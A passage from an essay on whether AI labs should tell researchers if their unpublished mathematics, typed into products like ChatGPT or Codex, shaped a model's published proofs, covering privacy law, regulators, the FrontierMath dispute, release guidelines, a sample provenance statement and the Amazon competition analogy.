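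Without legal pressure, labs tend to disclose little about data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scored developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can sell models and still be open on most of the indicators, though IBM competes less directly to build the most capable models.

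### Asking for one's own data

Under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company whether it is processing their personal data and why, and can request a copy of that data. The company normally has a month to reply.

Personal data is any information relating to an identifiable person, which can include intellectual work. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, asked to see his exam script. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that his written answers were his personal data, partly because they reflected his knowledge and way of thinking. A chat under Thom's own account in which he tries out approaches to the expander matching problem seems at least as personal as those answers.

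In 2023 the court also held that people are entitled to learn when a company's staff consulted their data and why, though not normally the employees' names. The case involved a man who had been both a customer and an employee of Pankki S, a Finnish bank, and wanted to know who had looked at his customer data. Thom works in Germany, so he could try asking OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for the dates and purposes of every access to his chats that summer. The ruling concerned people looking things up, and it is less certain how a company would have to report access by an automated agent. OpenAI would also compile the answer itself, but a formal reply under the GDPR would be much harder to dismiss later than a one-sentence email. Buckmaster, as a customer in New York, probably can't use this route.

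The right of access is weaker for training data. The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data. If a company can no longer tell whose data it has, it generally doesn't have to find out, unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. Thom could supply copies of his chats and ask OpenAI to search for matching text. It is much more doubtful that a practice problem based on one of those chats would still count as information about him.

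The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports the findings of its investigation with the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. OpenAI told the regulators that it gives people access to information in its training datasets only if it can verify that the information relates "directly and uniquely" to them. Otherwise it tells them only whether their name appears in the datasets.

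This is close to useless for a mathematician. Thom's name is on published papers, so it would almost certainly appear in the datasets whether or not OpenAI had trained on his chats. A search for his name is also least likely to succeed in the chats themselves, because OpenAI separates conversations from user accounts and filters out identifying details before training on them.

The regulators were also dissatisfied with OpenAI's ordinary data export tool. It didn't always return all the personal information the company held about a user, and the results were hard to read. Users could request more, but OpenAI didn't make it easy to find out how. The company promised to improve the format within six months and to explain to users how to challenge an incomplete answer.

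### What the Canadian regulators found

The same investigation considered whether OpenAI should have trained on chats at all. It examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had refined using a subset of people's conversations with ChatGPT. All four regulators accepted that this served a legitimate purpose but objected to how OpenAI did it.

OpenAI argued that its users had given implied consent. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices found that it should have asked for express consent, because chats could contain sensitive information and many users didn't realise that a company might train on their conversations or have people review them. Quebec's regulator was more lenient about the notices, finding them adequate for people with an account or the mobile app, but not for users of the free web version. It was stricter about the default setting, concluding that Quebec's law required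 training on chats to be off unless the user turned it on.

If other jurisdictions adopted Quebec's view of defaults, many disputes of this kind would be simpler, because most users would not count as having agreed to training and a lab could exclude their sessions as a group. For now, that view is one regulator's reading of one province's law. OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings and maintained that it had largely complied.

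The four offices also reached different conclusions about OpenAI's compliance. The federal commissioner considered the complaint well founded but "conditionally resolved" by OpenAI's changes and promises. Alberta and British Columbia found that OpenAI hadn't obtained valid consent for the data it scraped from the web, and couldn't obtain it. Quebec treated consent and retention as unresolved. OpenAI must now send the offices quarterly reports, with evidence, until it has met its commitments.

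The federal commissioner took a more favourable view partly because of a new filter that masks names, phone numbers and similar details before training. Such a filter leaves a researcher's ideas in the data but makes them harder to trace, so a lab could satisfy a privacy regulator on this point and leave Thom worse informed.

The investigation shows that a determined regulator can learn things no user could find out. The offices interviewed OpenAI's staff, tested the models and received internal evaluations and long written submissions. But they were examining practices that affected millions of people, so they had no reason to trace one person's conversations through training. They were also slow, publishing their findings in May 2026, after OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025.

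OpenAI told the offices that it keeps some retired training datasets as a "historical benchmark for scientific integrity purposes". The passage seems to be mainly about data collected from websites. If the company also keeps its old sets of user conversations, it could still search them for a particular draft long after the model was finished, which may matter in later disputes.

### When a false privacy promise breaks US law

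The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so users there depend more on what companies choose to promise. Breaking those promises can be illegal, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against deceptive practices. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't need to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

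The clearest example would be a lab that tells users their new conversations won't be used for training once they change a setting, and then trains on them anyway. The statement would be false, and it would plainly matter to someone deciding where to type a proof. An engineering mistake wouldn't necessarily be a defence. In January 2024, FTC staff warned companies that sell access to AI models to keep such promises, including promises not to train on customers' data, even through a workaround. Training on rewritten versions of opted-out chats might well count as a workaround.

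A company takes on less legal risk when it promises less and words its statements vaguely. "We may use your content to improve our services", for example, is difficult to prove false. OpenAI's "categorical" denial about Buckmaster's last two months of prompts is more specific, and it could influence whether other researchers keep using Codex. If it turned out to be false, the FTC would at least have something definite to examine. Sellke's private email to Thom would be a weaker basis for a case, because he was answering one person and didn't make clear what he was denying.

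The possible consequences go beyond a fine. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, which it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping photos after people deactivated their accounts. The company had to delete those people's photos and videos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads. A similar order against a leading lab would be very expensive, so labs have a good reason to be careful with their promises, though the FTC also has a reason to hesitate before seeking such an order.

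CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed two of the labs involved, Anthropic and OpenAI, as part of an investigation, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. The subpoenas reportedly covered the companies' privacy policies, safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The reporting doesn't connect the investigation to the mathematicians' complaints, and most of the attention has been on safety.

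The FTC could still obtain records that no user can see, because it can subpoena internal documents about how a company handles opted-out data. But it would collect them for its own case, and it usually keeps such material confidential. Individuals can't sue under the federal ban themselves. If the FTC found that a lab had honoured its opt-outs, it might close the investigation, and Thom would never learn whether his chats had been checked.

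## What labs are asked to disclose with a research result

A lab can publish more than the law requires. In 2026, mathematicians drew up several lists of what they want from labs that announce AI-generated results. They mostly ask for things related to the proof itself, such as proper citations, the prompts and a version that people can read. Few requests would help someone in Buckmaster's or Thom's position.

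### FrontierMath

OpenAI's access to other people's unpublished mathematics had already caused an argument in January 2025. The argument was about FrontierMath, a benchmark (a set of test questions for comparing models) that the research organisation Epoch AI had announced two months earlier. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed difficult problems, and Epoch kept most of them private so that models couldn't learn the answers from the web.

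OpenAI had funded the work, but its contract with Epoch kept the funding confidential until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch then added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. The arrangement became widely known in January, after a user of the forum LessWrong complained that Epoch hadn't told all the contributors who was paying.

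Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally. He conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 so it could run its own tests.

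In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got a score of about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, because the released model was different from the one that got the December score. The December test may also have used more computing power and a different selection of problems.

The contributors had written their problems for a client, unlike a customer typing a draft into Codex. But they had similar questions about who could see their work and whether a model would train on it, and they too had to rely on OpenAI's word about training.

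In July 2026, Epoch AI launched a benchmark of unsolved problems, which avoids part of the difficulty because there is no answer key to share. According to Epoch's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four attempts at a problem, with up to a million tokens of output per attempt and tools for running code and searching the web. If a checking program accepts a solution, a mathematician must confirm it before Epoch adds it to the headline count. Readers therefore know what a model could use during the test, but not what its maker had trained it on.

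### The advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its internal model had produced many more mathematical results, but gave no details. It approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They agreed with OpenAI to form an independent group, AGMAI, instead and invited others to join, according to the group's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. AGMAI is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood.

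Another member, Martin Hairer, defended the group against suspicions that it worked for OpenAI. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on what they say in public, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". He admits that labs can ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity. The mathematician Jerome Buzzi replied under the post that if companies had been interested in meeting academic standards, they could easily have hired academics to help.

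AGMAI asked mathematicians how labs should release results responsibly and received over 600 replies. On September 29, 2026, it published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*. The group first asks labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. It then makes recommendations for labs that do so anyway, and says "a clear plurality" of respondents support these recommendations.

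If a mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI recommends the usual route of a preprint, peer review and talks. If nobody understands it yet, the lab should publish:

- the name of the model and the prompts
- the model's reasoning, which the lab may summarise
- the time taken and the estimated cost of the computation
- an account of "how exactly AI came to be used on that particular problem"
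- for a large batch of results, how the lab chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the models failed to solve.

The group also wants labs to search the literature for related ideas and cite whoever introduced them, even if the model found them independently. It asks labs to formalise proofs in a language like Lean as far as possible, and to deposit results in a repository that no lab controls and that records later changes.

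These recommendations for the initial release don't cover training data or users' conversations. This may be partly because the survey was about a specific situation, in which OpenAI was holding back a large number of results and the most pressing question was how to release them.

Some of the items would still have helped Buckmaster. A full set of prompts would reveal whether someone had pasted in an idea from the pair's drafts, and dates on the prompts would show when OpenAI turned to forcing. The account of how AI came to be used on the problem should include the rumour that started the effort and, ideally, the rumour's contents. The model's reasoning might contain traces of the pair's drafts, but a summary could easily leave them out.

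None of these items would reveal whether a model had trained on someone else's work. If it had learned a technique from someone's session, the prompts could be ordinary and the technique could appear in its reasoning as an original idea. The literature search wouldn't find the source, because the work is unpublished.

The list of disclosures applies only to proofs that nobody understands yet, so a lab could avoid it by employing a mathematician to master a proof, then publishing the proof in the ordinary way without the prompts. This would be normal for a human proof, but when the lab also stores other people's drafts, a mathematician's understanding of the argument doesn't show where the model got it.

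### What other mathematicians have asked for

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which came before both disputes, asks mathematicians to include a section in their papers on the tools and computing resources they used. It also asks them to try to find and credit the sources behind an AI-assisted result, and to say so in the paper if they can't do this satisfactorily. The declaration grew out of a conference of about 60 people in September 2025, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

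That last request would fit OpenAI's situation well. A lab that can't rule out a contribution from users' data could say so in the paper, where later readers would find it. OpenAI put its caveat in the announcement on its website.

The Leiden Declaration addresses training in a passage about authors' rights and publishing agreements, where Alper and colleagues write that "material should not be used as training data without consent". Read broadly, this covers a draft typed or pasted into a chatbot, but the declaration doesn't mention chats, opt-outs or product users. Alper and colleagues seem to have been thinking mainly of publications and formal libraries, which they describe elsewhere as sources of training data. The declaration also asks collaborations between mathematicians and industry to follow the same standards as everyone else, but it is less clear about a company that produces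 a proof with its own staff and agents.

On September 11, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists issued a statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They complain that labs often rush to announce solutions, without time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work. They warn of "severe attribution and plagiarism questions" and call for urgent action, but don't request any particular disclosure or mention user data. Hairer says nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement by September 22, and he traces AGMAI's formation to OpenAI's response to the statement.

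Thirty-two mathematicians from academia, government and industry met at a Harvard summit on October 22 and 23. None of the ten main recommendations in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) mentions training data or users' data. The two closest call for updated professional norms on fairness and attribution, and for lasting partnerships between universities and industry.

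The summit's participants also want mathematicians to place less value on being the first to prove something, especially when an AI tool can produce the argument with little work. They would give credit for independent proofs and partial progress that overlap with an AI-generated result. This could reduce what Buckmaster and Alpöge lose when a lab publishes first, but it wouldn't help them find out whether the lab had used their drafts.

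The most direct response to the problem is *AI and Mathematical Research* (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026), a position paper dated September 15. It proposes that unpublished research be protected by default. When a university provides access to an AI product, the AI provider should use researchers' inputs, and anything derived from them, only to deliver the service. Training, model improvement, evaluation and the provider's own research would each need explicit consent. The consent requirement for evaluation would cover test items made from users' questions.

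Alfes and colleagues' next principle, which applies to all providers, is that no one with privileged access to other people's unpublished ideas may use it to beat them to a result. They compare such use to front-running in finance, where a broker who knows that a client is about to place a large order trades first to benefit from it. They want similar safeguards in AI companies, including barriers between customers' information and the company's research, and data flows that outsiders can audit.

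The rule explicitly applies however the information travels, so a lab couldn't satisfy it by showing only that its agents hadn't opened any files. Saying that it "cannot rule out" access would also fall short, because the lab is supposed to be able to trace the data. A rumour describing someone's method would presumably count as access to a non-public idea, but it is less clear whether merely hearing that someone had succeeded would.

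Thom is a party to one of the disputes, so it isn't surprising that the paper covers his case so well. The principles would still apply equally to a university, a journal reviewer or OpenAI. But they are rules for handling data and don't include a form that a lab could complete when it publishes a proof.

### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI released its backlog of results on October 6, a week after AGMAI's recommendations, and credited the group's advice. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

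This was an improvement on OpenAI's August batch of ten results, which it had publicised with little care about earlier work. Howlett reports in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that OpenAI had claimed no one had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University recognised a central argument in one proof as coming from a paper he co-wrote in 2016, which OpenAI hadn't properly cited. OpenAI later corrected the announcement. Miller could support his complaint with a public paper, which he couldn't have done if the work had been unpublished.

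The table compares AGMAI's recommendations with the October release. The information about OpenAI comes mainly from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and from Leech and colleagues.

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | "Internal frontier model", linked to the Navier–Stokes announcement |
| Prompts | For ten results |
| Summarised reasoning | For the same ten results |
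| Time taken | An average equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |
| Estimated cost | The same measure; Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result |
| How AI came to be used on each problem | Testing of the model; the announcement has no details on individual problems |
| Number of failures | About 4,000 problems attempted, with 372 in the release |
| Repository that no lab controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, while it explores community-hosted alternatives |
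| Record of later changes | A public history, with three withdrawals and 14 repairs by October 10 |
| Formal proofs | Complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| Support for human understanding | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI's most useful disclosure was probably the number of attempts, which The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) also reported. The 372 successes from about 4,000 problems give a success rate of roughly 9%. Leech and colleagues contrast this with 45% in an earlier announcement. The two rates may well come from different sets of problems, so how a lab chose its problems also matters.

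The prompts are the weakest part of OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Publishing a few hundred prompts would be much easier than publishing 2.7 million messages from the Navier–Stokes effort. If OpenAI used nearly the same prompt every time, ten examples might be representative, but OpenAI could say that it did. At least one important result, partial progress towards the then unproved Riemann hypothesis, came from outside the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing power than the average.

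It is also hard to ask about a model's training without knowing the model's name. OpenAI links the phrase "internal frontier model" to its Navier–Stokes announcement, which suggests that the two models are the same or closely related. But OpenAI was still training that model in September, and an October version could have learned from conversations that weren't in the September version's training data. A cut-off date for user data is useful only if readers know which version it applies to.

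OpenAI doesn't mention training data or customers' data in the October announcement. But after this release, anyone who had discussed one of the 372 problems in ChatGPT or Codex has a reason to ask what Thom asked in August.

OpenAI promises to keep updating its disclosure standards. It changed its practice in several ways within a few weeks of hearing from mathematicians, which suggests that it might answer questions about user data if an influential group asked it to.

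### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind has also been slow to explain its work. In 2024 it announced that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but it took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. The paper described how AlphaProof had practised on millions of problems that a model had translated into formal language. Readers need this kind of detail about derived data to trace a result's provenance, but it would have come much too late to help settle a dispute over priority.

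Anthropic faces the same questions when its models produce research. In November, a month after OpenAI's partial result, Alpöge announced a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Even if every step of the proof had a published precedent, that wouldn't show whether the model had been trained on other customers' Claude sessions. Anthropic would have to answer that question separately, as OpenAI would for Navier–Stokes.

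### A specimen provenance statement

The newsletter article *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) asks whether a closed model can prove where its ideas came from. A lab can publish a provenance statement, an account of the data, prompts and human knowledge that went into a result, though a page of text can't prove where the ideas came from. AGMAI's list already covers prompts and computation, so the specimen below focuses on what the list leaves out. The middle column gives what is public about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and the last column shows what is missing.

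| Question | Navier–Stokes: public facts | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Which versions of the model worked on the problem? | An internal model that OpenAI began training on August 28, then a further-trained version | Version names and the date of the switch |
| What is the latest date of any user data in training, including derived data? | OpenAI denies any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts over roughly the two months before September 9 | The cut-off date for each version |
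| Was user data eligible for training? | OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out a contribution from de-identified data | Yes or no for this model, with the products and training stages |
| Did the lab search for the accounts of known competitors? | OpenAI made a specific denial about Buckmaster's recent prompts, without describing a search | Whether it searched, which accounts and periods it covered, and whether it included derived data |
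| What data could the agents open? | They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet; OpenAI says it isolated and monitored them | Whether the system blocked access to customers' files, and the date of the internet copy |
| Did staff or contractors open competitors' sessions? | OpenAI says its researchers saw none of the pair's work and nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem | Any access for other purposes, such as rating answers |
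| What had staff heard about competing work? | Rumours on September 1 that someone had resolved two Millennium problems; an email from Buckmaster on September 3 | Who heard what and when, and whether anyone mentioned the method |
| Who checked these answers? | OpenAI made the statements itself | The name and role of the checker, and the records they used |

Some blanks need only a date or a yes or no. Others depend on records that OpenAI may not have kept, so the form should allow for missing records. For each question about data, a lab could answer "we searched and found nothing", "we did not search" or "our records can't answer this". Thom would have learned much more from any of these than from "that did not happen".

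The question about rumours needs particular care because the two sides describe the start of the effort differently. In a passage quoted by Willison, Buckmaster writes that OpenAI eventually agreed it had sent its first prompt "after information about our work had reached OpenAI". OpenAI refers to rumours about two solved Millennium problems. Both could be describing the same message, or OpenAI could have heard more than it has said. It would help if staff wrote down what they had heard before they launched the agents, while they still remembered it and were not yet in a dispute.

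Competitors' accounts also raise a privacy problem, because a lab shouldn't reveal in public who uses its products or what they are working on. For most results, it could report how many accounts it had searched for and whether it had their owners' permission, and give the details privately to the people concerned. It also shouldn't use the form as an excuse to ask rivals for their methods, since the account names and relevant dates would be enough to start a search.

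A completed statement should also include the date the lab learned whose work might overlap with its own, and what it did afterward. Buckmaster's email of September 3 identified both members of the pair two days before the agents finished. From then on, OpenAI could have excluded their accounts from further training and preserved the access logs.

Someone who did not work on the proof should sign the statement. A member of the lab's privacy team with access to the logs would be better than the researcher who announced the result, and could at least state which records they had opened.

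## Arguments for and against a duty to disclose

A lab that had kept the right records could fill in most of the specimen statement. People disagree more about whether a law, a contract or professional custom should require it to. They also mean different things by disclosure, so a good objection to publishing training records may not apply to answering one user's yes-or-no question.

### Users, credit and evidence

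Researchers who want to keep an idea private have to decide what to type, which settings to use and which company to trust. To decide well, they need to know what happened to their earlier drafts. In *Your data never left your computer*, koutian (2026) points out that Buckmaster had to ask OpenAI, and that its answer was the only evidence he had. The promises that companies make most readily don't help much. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that five AI providers all promise, in some form, not to sell users' data. That keeps the data from other companies, but a mathematician has more reason to worry about what the provider itself does with it.

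A sceptic could reply that people rely all the time on services they can't inspect, and that a company that breaks its privacy promises risks legal penalties. This is a fair answer for most customers but a weaker one for researchers, because few of the other companies whose services they use also publish theorems, and because penalties only deter a company that expects someone to find out.

The argument about credit concerns everyone who reads a result, as well as people who fear they lost credit for an idea. Popular AI argues that research credit depends on who supplied the decisive idea and whether anyone can audit where it came from. OpenAI has recognised Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority on the Euler equations with a force, which it could establish by comparing dates. Its Navier–Stokes paper also places the construction in a line of work that includes Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's. Both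 acknowledgements credit public work, and neither shows whether Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts contributed to the Navier–Stokes proof.

One argument against a duty to disclose is that mathematicians pick up ideas from talks and conversations and often forget where they got them. If everything that shaped a model earned credit, the author list would include much of the profession. But mathematicians have a stricter custom for work they see in confidence. A referee who reads a rival's unpublished manuscript shouldn't use it to prove the theorem first. A draft in a private Codex session seems closer to that manuscript than to a seminar talk, at least if its author reasonably expected privacy.

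The third argument is that only the lab has the evidence. This alone is a weak reason to require disclosure, since a company doesn't have to open its files whenever somebody accuses it of something. But the lab has this evidence because it stored the customer's work, so the customer has a better claim to an answer than a stranger would.

Disclosure would benefit an innocent lab. Smithsonian magazine repeats a claim by Joseph Perla, who runs the software company TrustedRouter, that all the labs "read your chats and copy ideas" every day. The article includes no evidence for this, but a lab that has never done it can't refute the claim by denying it again.

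### Amazon and its sellers

Axios asks whether AI labs are now competing with their own customers, and in mathematics they are. During the September phone calls, the people answering Buckmaster's question about his data were also discussing with him how to share the credit. That is a conflict of interest even if every answer was honest. OpenAI could reply that a single theorem is worth little to it, and it has said it doesn't intend to claim the Millennium Prize. But it also says it released the proof to report on its models' progress, and a reputation for progress helps a company sell models.

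European regulators have already dealt with Amazon, which runs a marketplace for independent sellers and competes with them by selling its own goods there. If a seller spends a year finding out which bicycle lamp people want, and Amazon can see the seller's sales figures, it can stock a similar lamp without taking the same risk. A lab could likewise use a year of someone else's drafts to learn which approaches to a theorem are worth pursuing.

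The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Amazon in July 2019 and sent the company its objections on November 10, 2020, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts commitments by Amazon barring it from using marketplace seller data* (2022). Its preliminary view was that Amazon was dominant in marketplace services in France and Germany, and that it distorted competition by using sellers' non-public data to calibrate its own retail decisions.

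The Commission never turned this into a final finding. In December 2022 it made Amazon's promises legally binding and closed the case without a sanction, according to Cuatrecasas' *The European Commission accepts Amazon’s commitments and closes its investigation*. Amazon agreed to keep its retail business from using confidential data about what independent sellers do on the marketplace, including anything "derived from" it. RTTNews' *EC Accepts Amazon's Commitments On E-Commerce Marketplace* (2022) reports that the promise covers use of the data by Amazon's algorithmic tools as well as its employees. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amazon commitments addressing allegation of non-public data usage by EU Commission* adds that it covers aggregate as well as individual data.

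An independent trustee monitors Amazon's compliance. When the European Commission (2022) first published the proposals that July, it said the trustee would report to it regularly and the commitments would last five years. The final version lengthened some of Amazon's other commitments but not the one on data. It also gave the trustee stronger powers and sellers a central way to complain, according to SCL's *European Commission accepts commitments by Amazon* (2022). If Amazon breaks its commitments, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover.

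Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Amazon "can no longer abuse its dual role" (quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Amazon’s EU pledges to be legally binding*). This overstated the outcome, because the Commission had only reached preliminary findings of abuse.

### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union has a similar ban in its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which entered into force in November 2022, a month before the Commission accepted Amazon's commitments. Article 6(2) prohibits very large online platforms that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers" from using their business users' non-public data to compete with them. The ban extends to aggregated data and anything a gatekeeper can infer from those users' commercial activities.

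Unlike in an antitrust case such as Amazon's, the Commission doesn't have to prove dominance each time, and the gatekeeper has to "ensure and demonstrate" that it complies. The Commission can demand access to data and algorithms, inspect premises, appoint outside auditors and order a company to keep relevant documents. These powers are one answer to the problem that only the company holds the evidence.

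The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) reports that gatekeepers typically comply by restricting who can open the data, training staff and carrying out internal audits. At one company, staff must request access, and the legal team checks a random sample of the requests every week. The Commission accepts that users may not be able to see such changes. It says it has evidence that its scrutiny has led gatekeepers to hold back from problematic conduct, but it doesn't describe that evidence, so outsiders have to trust the regulator instead of the company.

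None of this protects someone who types a proof into Codex or Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the seven gatekeepers in the April 2026 staff document, and the DMA has no separate category for AI services. The Commission's staff think Article 6(2) "may also apply" if a gatekeeper uses business users' non-public data to compete with those users in AI services. That could matter for Google and Microsoft, which are gatekeepers because of other products.

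On December 8, 2026, the Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure under the DMA, the first cloud services to be designated. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). From June 2027, if a start-up sold a theorem-proving tool and stored its customers' proofs on Azure, Microsoft could not use those proofs to build a rival tool. But Kirkwood notes that few of the DMA's articles were written with cloud services in mind, and the Commission is still investigating how well the Act works for them.

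Designating OpenAI as a gatekeeper might not help Buckmaster either. Article 6(2) protects only business users, which the DMA defines as those who use a platform to provide goods or services to others. A mathematician working on a proof in Codex is probably an end user. The DMA also has a lighter regime for companies that don't yet have an entrenched position but soon will, and the Commission can't impose Article 6(2) under it.

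ChatGPT does fall under the strictest part of a different law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, which brings independent audits and data access (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). However, these duties apply to its search function, "the part of ChatGPT that retrieves, not the part that talks" (Stan, 2026, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*). An audit of web search is unlikely to show whether OpenAI trained a model on Thom's chats.

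Some respondents to the European Commission's consultation on the Digital Markets Act (DMA) wanted Article 6(2) to cover gatekeepers' use of business users' data to improve their AI. Others suggested requiring gatekeepers to disclose whether and how they train AI on business users' copyrighted works. A smaller group, including gatekeepers and their affiliates, urged caution, arguing that the AI market is young and competitive. The Commission has left open whether to add AI services to the DMA.

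### Sales figures and ideas

The Amazon comparison explains the incentives well. In both cases, a company provides a service, sees its customers' confidential work and competes with them, and the customers can't see inside the company. The terms of Amazon's promise also fit AI labs. A rule for AI research would need to cover derived data and automated agents, because those are the most likely ways for an idea to spread.

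The comparison with Amazon is weaker on market power. The Commission based its case on Amazon's dominance, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge used two competing labs' products at once. A mathematician can stop using OpenAI's products more easily than a seller can leave the marketplace where the shoppers are. But switching doesn't take back a year of drafts already shared, and the next lab may publish research too.

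Access to sales figures is also easier to restrict than access to drafts. If Amazon's retail staff lose access to a seller's figures, they can't use them in new decisions. A lab can't withdraw a draft in the same way from a model already trained on it, so a ban like Amazon's would have to take effect before training.

The biggest difference is that a competitor can't independently discover a shop's sales figures. If Amazon's buyers know how many lamps a seller sold last Tuesday, they almost certainly got the number from the seller's data. But a model that produces the same proof strategy as someone's unpublished work might have done so without access to that work, so the match could be innocent.

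The Amazon case also didn't produce a duty to disclose. Amazon agreed not to use the data, and the trustee reports to the Commission, not to the sellers. A seller who suspects that Amazon copied a product can complain but has no right under this arrangement to see the records. The case is a much better precedent for a confidential check than for a public statement about every theorem.

### Trade secrets, privacy and tracing

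xAI made the trade-secret argument against California's training-data law, and part of it is convincing. A lab may have spent years learning which conversations are worth training on and how to turn them into exercises. A rival could copy the method from a detailed description at almost no cost.

But Buckmaster's question doesn't require a description like that, since a cut-off date for user data would answer much of it. OpenAI has also been fairly open about some of its methods. It published the number of agents and messages used for the Navier–Stokes proof, and says it offered to show all its prompts to the pair, one of whom works for Anthropic.

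The DMA's rules on consumer profiling offer a compromise. A gatekeeper gives the Commission a full, independently audited description of its profiling techniques, then publishes an overview that can take business secrets into account. The staff document reports complaints that some companies' overviews contain only minimal information, so a lab allowed the same exception might also publish very little.

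OpenAI made the privacy argument when the New York Times, which was suing the company, demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI objected that people entrust it with some of the most sensitive information in their digital lives. At first sight, this objection doesn't apply to someone who asks only about their own account, since they don't need anyone else's conversations.

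The objection about other users' privacy applies once the lab searches de-identified data. Suppose OpenAI looked for passages resembling Buckmaster's drafts and found one that a third mathematician had written. Telling Buckmaster about the match would reveal that somebody else was working on the problem, and OpenAI might not be able to tell whose text it was. Joint projects raise a similar problem, since Thom can't consent to a search of his Dresden colleague's chats.

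Tracing is difficult for the reasons given earlier, and OpenAI's "cannot rule out" suggests that the company may not have the records. Privacy is a more serious objection than cost. To make tracing easy, a lab would have to keep a link between each training example and the account it came from, but labs de-identify data to remove that link. A strict duty to trace could make hundreds of millions of people's chats less private for the benefit of a few researchers.

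A lab could give some useful answers without such a link. If it kept all Codex sessions out of a training run, it could tell every Codex user so at once. For older data, it could admit that it can't answer from its records.

### Consent, suspicion and coincidence

Defenders of the labs can point out that users accepted the terms. If Buckmaster used a personal account, he could have opted out or paid for a business account. Labs can reasonably expect a professional with a valuable secret to read the settings.

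This is a decent argument that OpenAI was allowed to train on the sessions, but a poor one against telling users whether it did, because people who agree to training may still want to know whether it happened before they start another project. Excluding an account from training also doesn't by itself rule out that the model had access to the user's work at run time. And users who accept the terms agree to help improve a product, which many people wouldn't take to include helping the company prove their theorem before they do.

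Article 5(2) of the DMA lets gatekeepers combine personal data from different services if the user agrees. The ban in Article 6(2) has no such exception, so a platform can't avoid it by putting permission in its terms. Presumably this is because a business that depends on a platform has little choice but to accept them.

OpenAI also made the argument about endless demands in the New York Times case. In a letter to the judge, Ona Wang, quoted by Willison (2025), it warned that anyone suing an AI company could demand tens of millions of conversations "without first narrowing for relevance". The same worry applies to research. Around that time, 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and many of them have surely tried famous open problems. If just ten people asked about each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, the company would face 3,720 investigations, most of them pointless.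 A rival could also file requests to slow a lab down or gather information.

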